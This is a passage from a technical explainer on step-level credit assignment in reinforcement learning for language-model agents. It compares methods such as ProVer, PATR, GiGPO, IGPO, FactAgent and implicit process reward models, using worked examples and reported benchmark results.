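The weight is the action's importance in training, and the sensitivity is how strongly the action's probability responds to a change in the model. σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, and the cost is that of one rollout. All else equal, an action with a 0.5 chance of success should get five rollouts for every three given to an action with a 0.9 chance, and an action whose rollouts cost four times as much should get half as many.

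In Wordle, an agent trained this way won 85% of its games, compared with 79% for ordinary GRPO. Trees of rollouts also beat GRPO in single-turn mathematics, but where they branched made little difference. Fixing a bug that had applied the credit to the wrong tokens mattered more, raising accuracy on one set of problems from 54.7% to 78.1%.

### Letting a judge choose the step to test

ProVer runs rollouts around only one short part of a trajectory. In *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) add it to GRPO with eight attempts per task and use it only when one to three of them succeed.

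In the propose step, a language model judge reads the shortest successful attempt in full and short previews of the failed ones. It can search the failures and open any part of them. It looks for a mistake that several failures share, then picks the shortest segment of the successful attempt that solves or avoids the problem. The segment can be at most four turns long and can't include the final action.

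To verify a segment, the system restores the environment to the points just before and just after it, and the current policy makes eight rollouts from each. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's progress.

If the difference is positive, ProVer adds it to the GRPO credit of the tokens in the segment. All other tokens keep their usual credit.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the shoe task succeed. Jung and colleagues use a form of GRPO that subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, so every step of a successful attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Because the agent bought black shoes in several failed attempts, the judge proposes the choice of blue as a candidate. In the earlier figures, this choice raises the chance of success from 0.54 to 0.9, so its credit rises to about 0.75 + 0.36 = 1.11, while the other steps stay at 0.75.

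The judge only selects which segments to test, so a bad suggestion mostly wastes 16 rollouts. It can also bias the reward, because eight rollouts from each end of a segment give a noisy estimate of the segment's gain. If a segment makes no difference and the chance of success is 0.5, the estimated gain has a standard error of 0.25 and is positive 40% of the time. ProVer discards negative estimates, so such a segment receives an average bonus of about 0.1. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

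ProVer also leaves much of the original credit problem unsolved. It still gives positive credit to harmful detours in successful attempts and penalizes good steps in failed ones.

### ProVer's gains and overhead

Jung and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and a Wikipedia search task. The table gives average accuracy across the three tasks.

| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
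|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer's rollouts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Rollouts at fixed points in each successful attempt | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Credit directly from a judge's scores | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

ProVer improves on GRPO by 5.4 and 4.3 points, or 9.9% and 7.1% in relative terms. The second row shows that extra attempts alone don't explain these gains.

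Choosing the segment well was essential. When Jung and colleagues tested random segments with the 4B model, average accuracy was 59.7%, slightly below GRPO. On the search task, rollouts showed a positive gain for 19.5% of random segments, compared with 58.5% to 72.4% of the segments judges chose.

The judge didn't have to be especially capable. With a 9-billion-parameter model that Jung and colleagues ran themselves as the judge, the average was 62.8%, compared with 64.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, the default, and 62.4% for the full GPT-5.4. The full model is probably not worse at judging than the mini, so differences of about two points may be due to chance. The reported margins of error come from repeated tests of the trained agents and don't measure variation between training runs.

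The next table shows ProVer's overhead for the 4B model. The first column is based on how many extra attempts Jung and colleagues gave GRPO to match ProVer's rollouts.

| Task | Extra rollouts | Extra generated tokens | Judge's cost for 100 training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 9% | 2.4% | $4.00 |
| WebShop | 33% | 11.6% | $10.81 |
| Wikipedia search | 21% | 16.8% | $5.69 |

The number of tokens rose less than the number of rollouts, partly because ProVer's rollouts start in the middle of a task. Training time rose by 10% on ALFWorld and 62% on the search task, more than expected from the token count.

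ProVer's overhead depends on how often the agent succeeds. The 4B model soon solved most ALFWorld tasks, so only about one group in twenty had one to three successes. With the 2B model, about one group in five did, and ProVer needed 40% more rollouts than GRPO. On very hard tasks, where all eight attempts usually fail, ProVer would use almost no extra rollouts but would also provide almost no benefit.

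### Step scores that only decide where to branch

A step score can also guide the collection of attempts without becoming part of the reward. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, PATR, which replaces GRPO's separate attempts with a tree.

For software tasks, PATR starts four attempts and pauses them every 13 turns to score their progress from 0 to 1. It splits the two most promising attempts into two continuations each. It stops an attempt early if its score is more than 0.5 below the median or if the agent repeats the same action six times. The remaining attempts continue as before. All attempts, including those stopped early, then go into an ordinary GRPO update with their outcome rewards.

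If every attempt runs for 50 turns, the tree grows from four attempts to six, eight and finally ten. This takes

4 × 13 + 6 × 13 + 8 × 13 + 10 × 11 = 344 actions,

compared with 400 for eight separate attempts.

The tree also improves credit assignment, even though PATR gives no step rewards. When a successful attempt and a failed one branch from the same opening turns, their credits largely cancel over those turns, as with the two shoe-buying attempts.

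Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on software tasks and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. One version of PATR used an existing PRM to score the attempts, and another used a language model combined with simple rules.

| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.2% |
| Tree with random branching | 24.8% |
| Branching by uncertainty about the next action | 25.4% |
| PATR with a language model as scorer | 26.0% |
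| PATR with a PRM as scorer | 27.2% |

About half of the five-point gain over GRPO came from using a tree, even with random branching. The PRM added another 2.4 points, or 12 of the 500 issues, which could be due to chance. Pausing every 15 turns instead of every 13 lowered the score to 23.4%, while pausing every 20 turns gave 24.6%. This uneven pattern suggests that luck contributed to the best result.

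The evidence is somewhat stronger in FrozenLake, a simple game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 66.5% for GRPO, 56.3% for random branching and 75.8% for PATR. With a 3-billion-parameter model, PATR's lead over random branching was only 1.6 percentage points. The score in FrozenLake was also based on the shortest safe path to the goal, which is a far more reliable guide than a PRM's score for unfinished software work.

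Since the PRM doesn't set the reward, a high PRM score doesn't directly increase the agent's reward. A poor PRM can still waste rollouts on bad branches or end good ones. Li and colleagues note that their PRM may favour longer responses.

### The bias from uneven branching

Splitting promising attempts changes the group average against which GRPO compares each reward. Suppose an agent chooses equally often among three openings, which lead to success 60%, 40% and 0% of the time. The average is 33%, so the 40% opening deserves a little credit. If six of the ten attempts in a tree begin with the best opening and two with each of the others, the average rises to

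0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 0% = 44%,

and GRPO penalises the 40% opening instead.

Li and colleagues accept this "controlled and localized bias" to get more informative attempts. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for it when the sampling preference is known. The method weights each branch by how often the policy would choose it, divided by how often the sampling method did. In the example, the weights are 0.33/0.6 for the best opening and 0.33/0.2 for the others, which brings the average back to 33%.

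TreeHCA looks for turns after which the model assigns a lower probability to the known correct answer. It returns to the point before such a turn, tries several alternatives and favours those that raise that probability. It runs only one alternative to the end, so it needs fewer full rollouts than testing every candidate. The credit calculation then corrects for this selection by giving less weight to the branches that sampling favoured. The correction is exact in theory but approximate in practice, because TreeHCA estimates the scores and rescales the weights. TreeHCA also needs a reference answer, which a question-answering dataset has but a shopping or software task may lack.

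PATR favors high scores, so it can also send rollouts to states where success is already nearly certain. *TRACE* (Zou, Wang et al., 2026) instead branches at states where success and failure are both likely. If V is the chance of success from a state, two rollouts from it have different outcomes with probability 2V(1 − V). This is 50% when V is 0.5, but only 9.5% when V is 0.95. *TRACE* trains a model to predict V and uses the predictions to distribute rollouts among tasks and among points within them. With Qwen3-14B, this raised average accuracy on multi-step questions by 2.8 points over competing methods that used the same amount of sampling.

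The two rules often agree on hard tasks, because when an agent usually fails, its most promising states are also the ones closest to an even chance of success. PATR's rule becomes wasteful as the agent improves.

### What the methods need from the environment

RRO, ProVer and PATR all must either return to an intermediate state or copy it. The table compares them on a 50-step task, with five rollouts per candidate and RRO's WebShop average of 1.86 candidates. The comparison assumes that ProVer tests a single turn near the middle and that no attempt ends early.

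| Method | Actions | States restored or copied | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five candidates at every step | 31,875 | 1,250 | A value for five actions at each step |
| RRO | about 11,900 | about 465 | Preference pairs at some steps |
| ProVer | about 390, plus the usual 400 for GRPO | 16 | Extra credit for one segment |
| PATR | about 340, instead of 400 for GRPO | 6 | A group of attempts with outcome rewards |

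RRO returns to every step, so it benefits most from fast snapshots. ProVer restores only two points, but the judge chooses them after the attempt is over, so the system has to save the state at every turn or repeat the earlier actions to get back to them. PATR's branch points are known in advance, so it can copy the environment while the attempt is still running.

Like other measures of progress, ProVer's estimate partly reflects luck if the environment's responses vary during the segment. ALFWorld, WebShop and a fixed copy of Wikipedia largely avoid this problem and are easy to restore.

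None of these methods can copy a real customer halfway through a conversation. Developers would have to use a simulated customer or learn from the one conversation that took place.

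## Step credit from trajectories already collected

Rollout labels for a single 50-step trajectory take thousands of actions, while sixteen complete attempts at the same task take 800. Several methods therefore compute step rewards from complete attempts alone. These methods don't have to return to the middle of a task, but complete attempts seldom show what would have happened after a different action. Each method fills that gap with an assumption, which determines the kind of mistake the method tends to make.

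### Correcting earlier predictions with later ones

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Suppose that a PRM gives the agent a 0.5 chance of success on the item page and a 0.9 chance after the next step. The second prediction rests on more information, so TD learning moves the first one towards it. The gap between them is the TD error:

δ = r + γ V(next situation) − V(current situation)

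Here r is any reward for the step itself, and γ is a discount on later rewards. In most agent tasks r is zero until the end, so if γ is 1, the TD error until then is the change in predicted value. Using the TD error assumes that the PRM's next prediction can stand in for rollouts from that point.

Xi and colleagues train their AgentPRM this way. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task, and the PRM predicts the value after every step. At the last step, the actual outcome reward takes the place of the prediction. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the TD errors from each step onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per step (taking γ as 1):

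advantage = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

The target for the PRM's prediction after a step is this advantage plus its prediction before the step. The PRM trains on these targets, and the updated PRM then provides the targets for the next batch of attempts.

The table shows this calculation for a failed attempt at the shoe task. Here, the PRM wrongly predicts that black shoes improve the agent's chances.

| Step | Predicted value after the step | TD error | Target, λ = 0.95 | Target, λ = 0.5 |
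|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open item | 0.5 | | | |
| Choose black | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.063 | 0.475 |
| Choose size 9 | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.035 | 0.350 |
| Buy | 0 (actual reward) | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 0.95, the advantage of choosing black is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 − 0.95² × 0.7 = −0.437. Adding the earlier prediction of 0.5 gives 0.063.

If λ were 1, every target would equal the outcome of that one attempt, making it unbiased but noisy, like a Monte Carlo estimate from a single rollout. A lower λ gives more weight to the PRM's own predictions, which vary less between attempts, but any errors in them spread to the targets for earlier steps. With λ at 0.5, the PRM's mistake about black shoes would take much longer to correct.

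Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. The outcome's weight in a target is λ raised to the number of steps still to come, so it shrinks as tasks get longer. At the first step, it is 77% in a six-step task, 38% in a 20-step task and 8% in a 50-step task. Xi and colleagues limited their agents to 6 or 20 rounds. In much longer tasks, the same setting would make early targets depend almost entirely on the PRM's own predictions, so its errors would be corrected slowly.

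AgentPRM's loss has two terms. The first penalises errors in the predicted value of each step ("promise"), and the second penalises errors in the predicted change from one step to the next ("progress"). Leaving out the second term lowered performance in the tests.

### What AgentPRM's eightfold figure measures

Xi and colleagues report that AgentPRM is over eight times more compute-efficient than other reward models. They measure efficiency by the number of attempts at test time, when the agent makes N complete attempts at a task and the reward model picks one. Averaged over three tasks, the agent needed about an eighth as many attempts with AgentPRM as with the baselines to reach the same score. The figure excludes the resources used for labeling and training.

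The selection used only the score of each attempt's last step. The eightfold figure is therefore evidence that AgentPRM is good at identifying successful attempts once they are over, but it is little evidence about its scores for intermediate steps. The same is true of a reinforcement learning experiment in which AgentPRM beat the baselines, because its last-step score served as the reward for the whole trajectory.

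Beam search is a better test of the intermediate scores. In the largest version, the agent tries eight next actions from each of eight partial attempts and keeps the eight highest-scoring results. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on WebShop, BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) and TextCraft (crafting items by recipe). The second row shows results for a PRM that learns to predict the outcome from each step, without TD learning or the progress term.

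| Reward model | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores whole attempts | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Predicts the outcome from each step | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The lead is large on WebShop and TextCraft, even with only about 100 test tasks in each. But beam search has to copy the environment at every step, so using AgentPRM this way requires saved states, which training it did not require.

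Rollout labels took 1.9 times as many tokens as TD learning on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The PRM trained on them also did slightly worse, scoring 70.5 on WebShop in the same beam search. However, soft labels would have been a fairer comparison, because these were hard labels from 16 rollouts per step, which overrate weak actions even more than the eight-rollout labels discussed earlier.

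### Splitting up the final reward

Another approach trains a model to predict the final reward from a partial trajectory, and credits each step with the change in the prediction. The idea comes from RUDDER (2019), which reassigns a delayed reward to the decisions that make the outcome predictable. Zhang describes an adaptation for language model agents, SPA-RL (2025). A small neural network estimates progress after each step on a scale from 0 to 1, and the step's credit is the increase since the previous step. The network is much smaller than the agent, so it adds negligible computation.

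In the shoe example, a perfect predictor would start at 0.54 and stay there while the agent searched and opened the item. It would rise to 0.9 after the agent chose blue and to 1 after it chose size 9. The credits would be 0, 0, +0.36, +0.10 and 0, which are the advantages worked out earlier.

A predictor trained on past attempts may instead learn from a coincidence. Suppose the agent, in careful attempts, tends to read the customer reviews and also to pick the right colour. The prediction might then rise from 0.54 to 0.8 when the agent opens the reviews, and from 0.8 to 0.9 when it chooses blue. Opening the reviews gets most of the credit although it changed nothing. The credits still add up to the right total, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

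*T2SPO* (2026) uses TabPFN, an existing model for predicting from tables of data, to estimate how far the agent has progressed at each new step. TabPFN takes past successful trajectories as examples, so the method doesn't need to train a predictor. It had a higher overall success rate than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. Since its examples are all successes, it may have trouble scoring a good route that no earlier attempt took.

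### Comparing actions from the same state

Different attempts at one task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these shared states to compare actions. Its method, GiGPO, starts from ordinary GRPO with eight attempts per task, then searches the finished attempts for identical states and groups all the actions taken from each one. Choudhury's grouping, described earlier, requires the whole history to match. GiGPO finds many more matches, including repeat visits within one attempt, because it compares only the current state.

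GiGPO scores each action by the final reward, discounted for every step between the action and that reward. The action's step credit is its score minus its group's average. GiGPO adds this step credit to the usual GRPO credit for the whole attempt.

Suppose two attempts reach the same page of results. In the first, the agent opens the second item, sees that it is wrong, goes back to the results, then opens the first item and buys it, for a reward of 1. In the second, the agent clicks "Next page" and never finds the shoes, for a reward of 0. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the average score over the three visits to the page is 0.54.

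| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step credit | GRPO credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open second item (attempt 1) | 0.73 | +0.19 | +0.5 | +0.69 |
| Open first item (attempt 1) | 0.90 | +0.36 | +0.5 | +0.86 |
| Next page (attempt 2) | 0 | −0.54 | −0.5 | −1.04 |

(The GRPO credit here is the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. Feng and colleagues tested both versions.)

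The ranking is right, and GRPO alone would have given the first two actions equal credit. But choosing the wrong item still earns positive credit because the agent recovered. It ranks below choosing the right one only because the detour delayed the reward by two steps, and without the discount both would score 1.

Now suppose that the two attempts had used different search terms and seen different pages, and that the first had opened the right item immediately. No state would occur twice, so every action would be alone in its group. Its score would equal the group's average, and its step credit would be zero. The method would then give the same credit as GRPO.

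States recurred often in ALFWorld. Throughout training, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one visit. Early on, more than a fifth contained ten or more, because the untrained agent kept repeating invalid actions or looping. By the end, most groups had six to eight visits, which suggests that all eight attempts were following much the same route. Those groups probably contain few different actions to compare.

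The next table shows the share of tasks solved by Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned value model | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

The gains over GRPO are 9 to 14 points and clearly exceed the variation between runs. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that trains a value model alongside the agent, did slightly better than GRPO with the 7B model but much worse with the 1.5B model on ALFWorld. This may be because the smaller value model made worse predictions.

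GiGPO costs almost nothing. Finding the matches and calculating the credits took 0.54 seconds of a training update that lasted about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (Feng and colleagues give the share as less than 0.002%, which doesn't fit their own timings.)

The comparison assumes that a matching state contains everything that affects what happens next. Two attempts may show the same web page but have different items in the basket, or one agent may remember already trying the second item. The actions then start from different situations, so the credit partly reflects what happened earlier. The estimates are also noisy because each visit contributes only one outcome, and comparing two similar actions reliably takes far more.

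Rare matches are a bigger problem in open-ended search, where a small change in a query brings up different documents. *EG-GRPO* (2026) therefore treats two attempts as in the same state if they have collected the same pieces of evidence, whatever queries they used. This requires training questions that come with a list of the relevant evidence, which synthetic questions can provide.

### Rewarding steps that make the answer more probable

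When a question has a known answer, developers can measure how close the agent is to it at any point. They append the correct answer to the trajectory so far and calculate the probability the model assigns to that answer. This requires no rollouts because the model only has to process existing text.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, base a step reward on this. In their method, IGPO, the reward for a step is

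log π(correct answer | trajectory after the step) − log π(correct answer | trajectory before the step),

where π is the policy in training and each log probability is an average over the answer's tokens. IGPO standardises these rewards within the group of attempts, does the same for the outcome rewards, and credits each step with its own reward plus the discounted rewards of the steps after it.

Unlike GRPO, this method lets the agent learn from a group in which every trajectory failed, because a search that found useful evidence still gets more credit than one that didn't. The calculation also takes little compute. Wang, Dai and colleagues append one copy of the answer for each step and prevent each copy from attending to anything after its own step, so a single pass gives all the probabilities. For ten steps, this is about three times as fast as running a separate pass for each.

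IGPO measures roughly the agent's chance of success if it had to stop and answer immediately, whereas the usual definition of value assumes the agent keeps working. A step that prepares for later ones, such as logging in to an archive, may leave the probability of the correct answer unchanged and so get no reward of its own. The discounted rewards from later steps partly make up for this.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, change two parts of the calculation. (Their TRACE is unrelated to the method of the same name that distributes rollouts.) They measure the probability with a frozen copy of the starting model, so the yardstick stays the same as the agent learns. They also measure progress as the share of the remaining gap that a step closes:

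credit = log(gap before the step / gap after the step)

The gap is the answer's negative average log probability plus 0.1. An agent that halves the gap earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, regardless of the gap's initial size.

Suppose an agent has to find out where a film's director was born, and the answer is a single token. The table uses invented probabilities to compare the two formulas before IGPO's standardisation.

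| Step | Probability of the answer, before and after | IGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the film and finds the director's name | 5%, 20% | +1.39 | +0.59 |
| Opens an irrelevant page | 20%, 18% | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Opens the director's biography | 18%, 60% | +1.20 | +1.09 |

IGPO gives slightly more credit to the first step, while TRACE gives much more to the step that nearly settles the question. In both columns, the total depends only on the first and last probabilities, so the agent can't increase it by adding pointless searches.

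A search may return only a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore credits each step with a weighted average of its own progress and that of the next two steps. This gives credit to the search, but also to any useless step that comes before a good one. With the published discount of 0.8, the irrelevant page in the example gets (−0.06 + 0.8 × 1.09)/1.8 = +0.45. Steps near the end also receive a share of the outcome credit, and every step gets the usual GRPO credit.

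Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on synthetic questions that require evidence from several documents, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. The average includes BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, and three tests on the open web.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | Average, 4B | BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | Average, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 16.7 |
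| GRPO | 30.0 | 29.5 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| GiGPO | 27.7 | 26.5 | 33.0 | 29.7 |
| TRACE | 35.6 | 34.0 | 42.6 | 38.1 |

The rise from 7.2 to 35.6 comes mostly from reinforcement learning in general, since GRPO reached 30.0 with outcome rewards alone. Step credit accounts for the other 5.6 points. GiGPO scored slightly below GRPO in this setting. Rare matches alone would have left the two level, so the shortfall may come from misleading matches or from chance.

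TRACE's results depended on how it calculated and weighted step credit. The 4B model scored 32.4 on BrowseComp-Plus with plain differences in log probability, similar to IGPO's, and 35.5 with the log-ratio formula. The longest look-ahead that Tao and colleagues tried lowered the score to 28.9, and putting too much weight on the step credit lowered it to 31.1. Using a later checkpoint as the frozen model made little difference (36.1). Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the larger differences are informative.

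### When the probability rises for the wrong reason

An agent can make the correct answer more probable without finding any evidence. If it writes "perhaps he was born in Vienna" and the answer is Vienna, the model becomes more likely to repeat the name. A lucky guess then gets the same kind of credit as a good search. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) addresses this by calculating the probability from only the question and the retrieved documents, leaving out the agent's thoughts and queries. A higher probability still doesn't show that a document supports the answer, since a page that mentions Vienna for some other reason may also raise it.

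*TIPS* calculates the probability with a separate teacher model and uses it for reward shaping. Each step's reward is the change in a measure of progress, a form chosen because it adds feedback without changing which policy is best.

A simple but weak check on these rewards is whether successful attempts earn more of them. *CIGPO* (2026), a paper on a related method, reports that across 3,972 trajectories, the total gain per trajectory averaged 4.06 when the answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong. But the comparison mixes easy and hard questions, and the paper notes that a larger gain may reflect an easier question. Comparing attempts at the same question, or removing a document and measuring the effect, would be a stronger test.

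All these methods need the correct answer, so they can reward steps in training but, unlike a PRM, can't guide an agent on a new question. They also work best when the answer is short. Tao and colleagues doubt that the approach carries over directly to a software agent, whose output may be a patch across several files. Many different patches can fix the same bug, so the probability of one particular patch is weak evidence of whether the agent is close to finding any of them.

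### Crediting facts that accompany success

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) looks at which facts the successful attempts had in common. In its method, FactAgent, the agent can search, record facts from the latest results in a store, or answer. The store replaces the full history in the agent's prompt, which keeps the prompt short. By the eighth turn, an agent that kept the full history had to read almost four times as much text.

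After a group of attempts at one question, FactAgent merges facts that mean the same thing, such as "A was born in B" and "A originates from B". It then estimates how often attempts with a given fact succeed:

estimated success = (successful attempts with the fact + 0.5) / (all attempts with the fact + 1)

The added constants move the estimate towards 0.5 when there is little data. The fact's utility is this estimate minus the group's success rate. Suppose three of eight attempts at the question about the film director succeed, a success rate of 0.375.

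| Fact | Attempts with the fact | Successes among them | Estimated success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director's name | 4 | 3 | 0.70 | +0.325 |
| The birthplace of a namesake | 3 | 0 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| The film's running time | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.375 |

FactAgent adds up the utilities of the distinct facts in the store and squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1. The reward for recording new facts is the change in this number, so recording the director's name before any other fact earns 0.31. A fifth of the reward goes to the search that found the fact. Recording the same fact again in other words earns nothing if the program detects the match.

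The estimate can also overrate irrelevant facts. In the example, the running time scores higher than the director's name because it appeared once, in a successful attempt. The pull towards 0.5 also distorts the scores when all the attempts have the same result. If all eight fail, the group's success rate is 0, but a fact that appeared once has an estimated success of 0.25. Every fact therefore gets a positive utility, with the rarest facts getting the largest. If all eight succeed, every fact gets a negative utility. Pulling the estimate towards the group's own success rate instead of 0.5 would avoid this distortion.

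The tests covered seven question sets, some of which require several searches. With Qwen2.5-7B, FactAgent gave exactly the right answer 51.2% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the best baseline and 47.7% for GiGPO. With the 3B model, it scored 45.4%, about a point above the best baseline. The next table shows the 7B results with parts of the method removed.

| Version | One-search questions | Several-search questions | All |
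|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.5% | 45.8% | 51.2% |
| Merging only facts with identical wording | 52.4% | 44.4% | 48.9% |
| No share of the reward for searches | 50.6% | 38.7% | 45.4% |
| Outcome reward only | 47.5% | 31.4% | 40.5% |

Part of the almost 11-point gain from step rewards in the last row only makes up for FactAgent's unusual format. Training with outcome rewards alone does little to teach the agent to record facts, and the share of relevant facts in its store did not clearly rise during training. Search-R1, a baseline that learns from outcomes and keeps the ordinary history, scored 43.2%, eight points below the full method.

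Because FactAgent compares attempts at the same question, easy questions don't inflate the utilities as they might in the *CIGPO* comparison. But facts that appear together still share the credit. If the same biography gives the director's birthplace and the name of his school, successful attempts may record both, and the school then gets as much credit as the birthplace. More attempts would not separate the two if the agent always records them together. To separate them, developers could delete one fact from the store and let the agent finish the task. This would be fairly easy here because the agent's state is only text, but each test would require new rollouts.

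## Step rewards read from the model's own probabilities

IGPO and TRACE need a known answer to measure an agent's progress. Another way to score an action is to compare its probability under two versions of a model, usually from before and after reinforcement learning. Training makes actions that lead to reward more likely, so a rise in probability suggests a good action. The score, called the implicit reward, is the logarithm of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one, multiplied by a constant β.

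### Where the formula comes from

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reference. Training then maximises

average reward − β × average of log [π(a) / π_ref(a)].

Suppose first that the agent makes a single decision, and that action a earns a reward of r(a). The policy that maximises this quantity is

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

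β log [π\*(a) / π_ref(a)] = r(a) − β log Z.

The last term is the same for every action, so the ratio determines the reward up to a constant. DPO uses the same formula.

For example, suppose the reference model chooses blue shoes 30% of the time and black 70%, and the trained model chooses blue 60% of the time and black 40%.

| Action | Reference | Trained model | Log ratio, in units of β |
|---|---|---|---|
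| Choose blue | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 |
| Choose black | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.56 |

The two scores differ by 1.25β, so if β is 0.1, blue is worth 0.125 more than black. This assumes that training reached the best policy. If training stopped halfway, the difference calculated from the ratio would be too small.

In a task with many steps, Q(s, a) takes the place of r(a), because an action also affects later rewards. The constant becomes V(s), the value of the current situation. Both subtract the penalties still to come, and V(s) also subtracts the penalty for the current step. The log ratio is then an advantage:

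β log [π\*(a) / π_ref(a)] = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If the action fully determines the next situation s′, then Q(s, a) is the step's reward plus V(s′), and the log ratio equals

r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

When these scores are summed over a trajectory, the intermediate values cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The total is the trajectory's reward minus the value at the start. Attempts at the same task share a starting value, so the total ranks them exactly as the outcome reward does. This is why the log ratio can serve as a reward for each step.

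### What changes when replies are unpredictable

Oh and colleagues point out that this cancellation fails when a tool or user can reply in different ways. Q(s, a) then contains the average value over all possible replies, while the trajectory continues from only one of them. The total becomes

trajectory's reward − value at the start − luck,

where luck is how much better the actual replies were than the average ones.

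Suppose a customer-service agent asks customers which order to cancel. Half answer and the task succeeds, while the other half hang up and it fails. The agent asks before the customer responds, so the probability of asking is the same in both cases. The implicit reward for asking is therefore also the same, although the outcome rewards are 1 and 0.

The log ratio still equals the advantage, because Q(s, a) averages over the replies. Oh and colleagues prove this for the best policy under the penalised objective and call the log ratio the "progress advantage". Unlike the difference between two successive values, the progress advantage gives the agent no credit for a lucky reply.

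The score also differs slightly from the advantage used so far, which averages to zero under the policy. In the shoe example, the trained model's average score is 0.6 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.19, in units of β. The average is positive because V(s) subtracts the current penalty and Q(s, a) doesn't. Adding up these scores therefore tends to favour long attempts, and averaging them per token avoids this.

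### Step scores from outcome labels

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) used the log ratio to train a PRM for mathematics without step labels. They started with complete solutions that a program had marked right or wrong. The PRM is a language model, and its score for a solution is β times the log ratio between the probability it gives the solution and the probability the reference model gives it. Training raises this score for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. A solution's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the score can be divided into one part for each step.

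Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total up to any step equals a kind of average of the final scores that could follow:

β log (average of exp(final score / β)),

taken over the reference model's possible continuations. The result lies between the ordinary average and the maximum. If half of the continuations score 1 and half score 0, the running total is 0.62 when β is 1, and 0.97 when β is 0.05, the setting in the experiments. Depending on the scale of the scores, an implicit PRM can therefore be almost as optimistic as a hard label.

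The proof uses only the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so the formula holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. The proof shows that the step scores are consistent with the score for the whole solution, but it doesn't show that either is accurate.

Yuan and colleagues tested the accuracy of implicit PRMs on MATH. They trained PRMs on about 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, then had them choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three other models. The best implicit PRM, trained with the DPO loss, chose a right answer 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.8% for a PRM trained on rollout labels. A version with a simpler loss that needs no pairs reached 48.4%, and the rollout method took 38.8 times as much computation as this version. A version with a third loss reached only 45.7%, about the same as ranking solutions by the starting model's own probabilities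 (45.8%).

Training the model to score solutions made it worse at writing them. It solved 45.2% of the problems before DPO training and 25.8% after. Developers who want a good implicit PRM may therefore need to keep it separate from the policy.

A fixed PRM also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, as Choudhury's experiments showed. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PRIME, which updates an implicit PRM throughout reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the PRM trains on the checked solutions. The policy then learns from both the outcome rewards and the PRM's score for each token. Because the PRM needs only outcomes, updating it requires no extra rollouts.

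Cui and colleagues report that PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes alone and improved results on difficult mathematics problems by 6.9%. They tested it on mathematics and programming, where the model writes a single reply. Each token fully determines the next situation, with no randomness from an environment.

### iStar: training an implicit PRM alongside an agent

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, adapted the idea to agents. In their method, iStar, the PRM usually starts as a copy of the agent. Each training update works as follows:

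1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores the outcomes.
2. The PRM trains on pairs of a better and a worse attempt, using the DPO loss on whole trajectories. The agent's latest version serves as the reference model.
3. The PRM gives each action a step reward of β log [π_PRM(a) / π_agent(a)].
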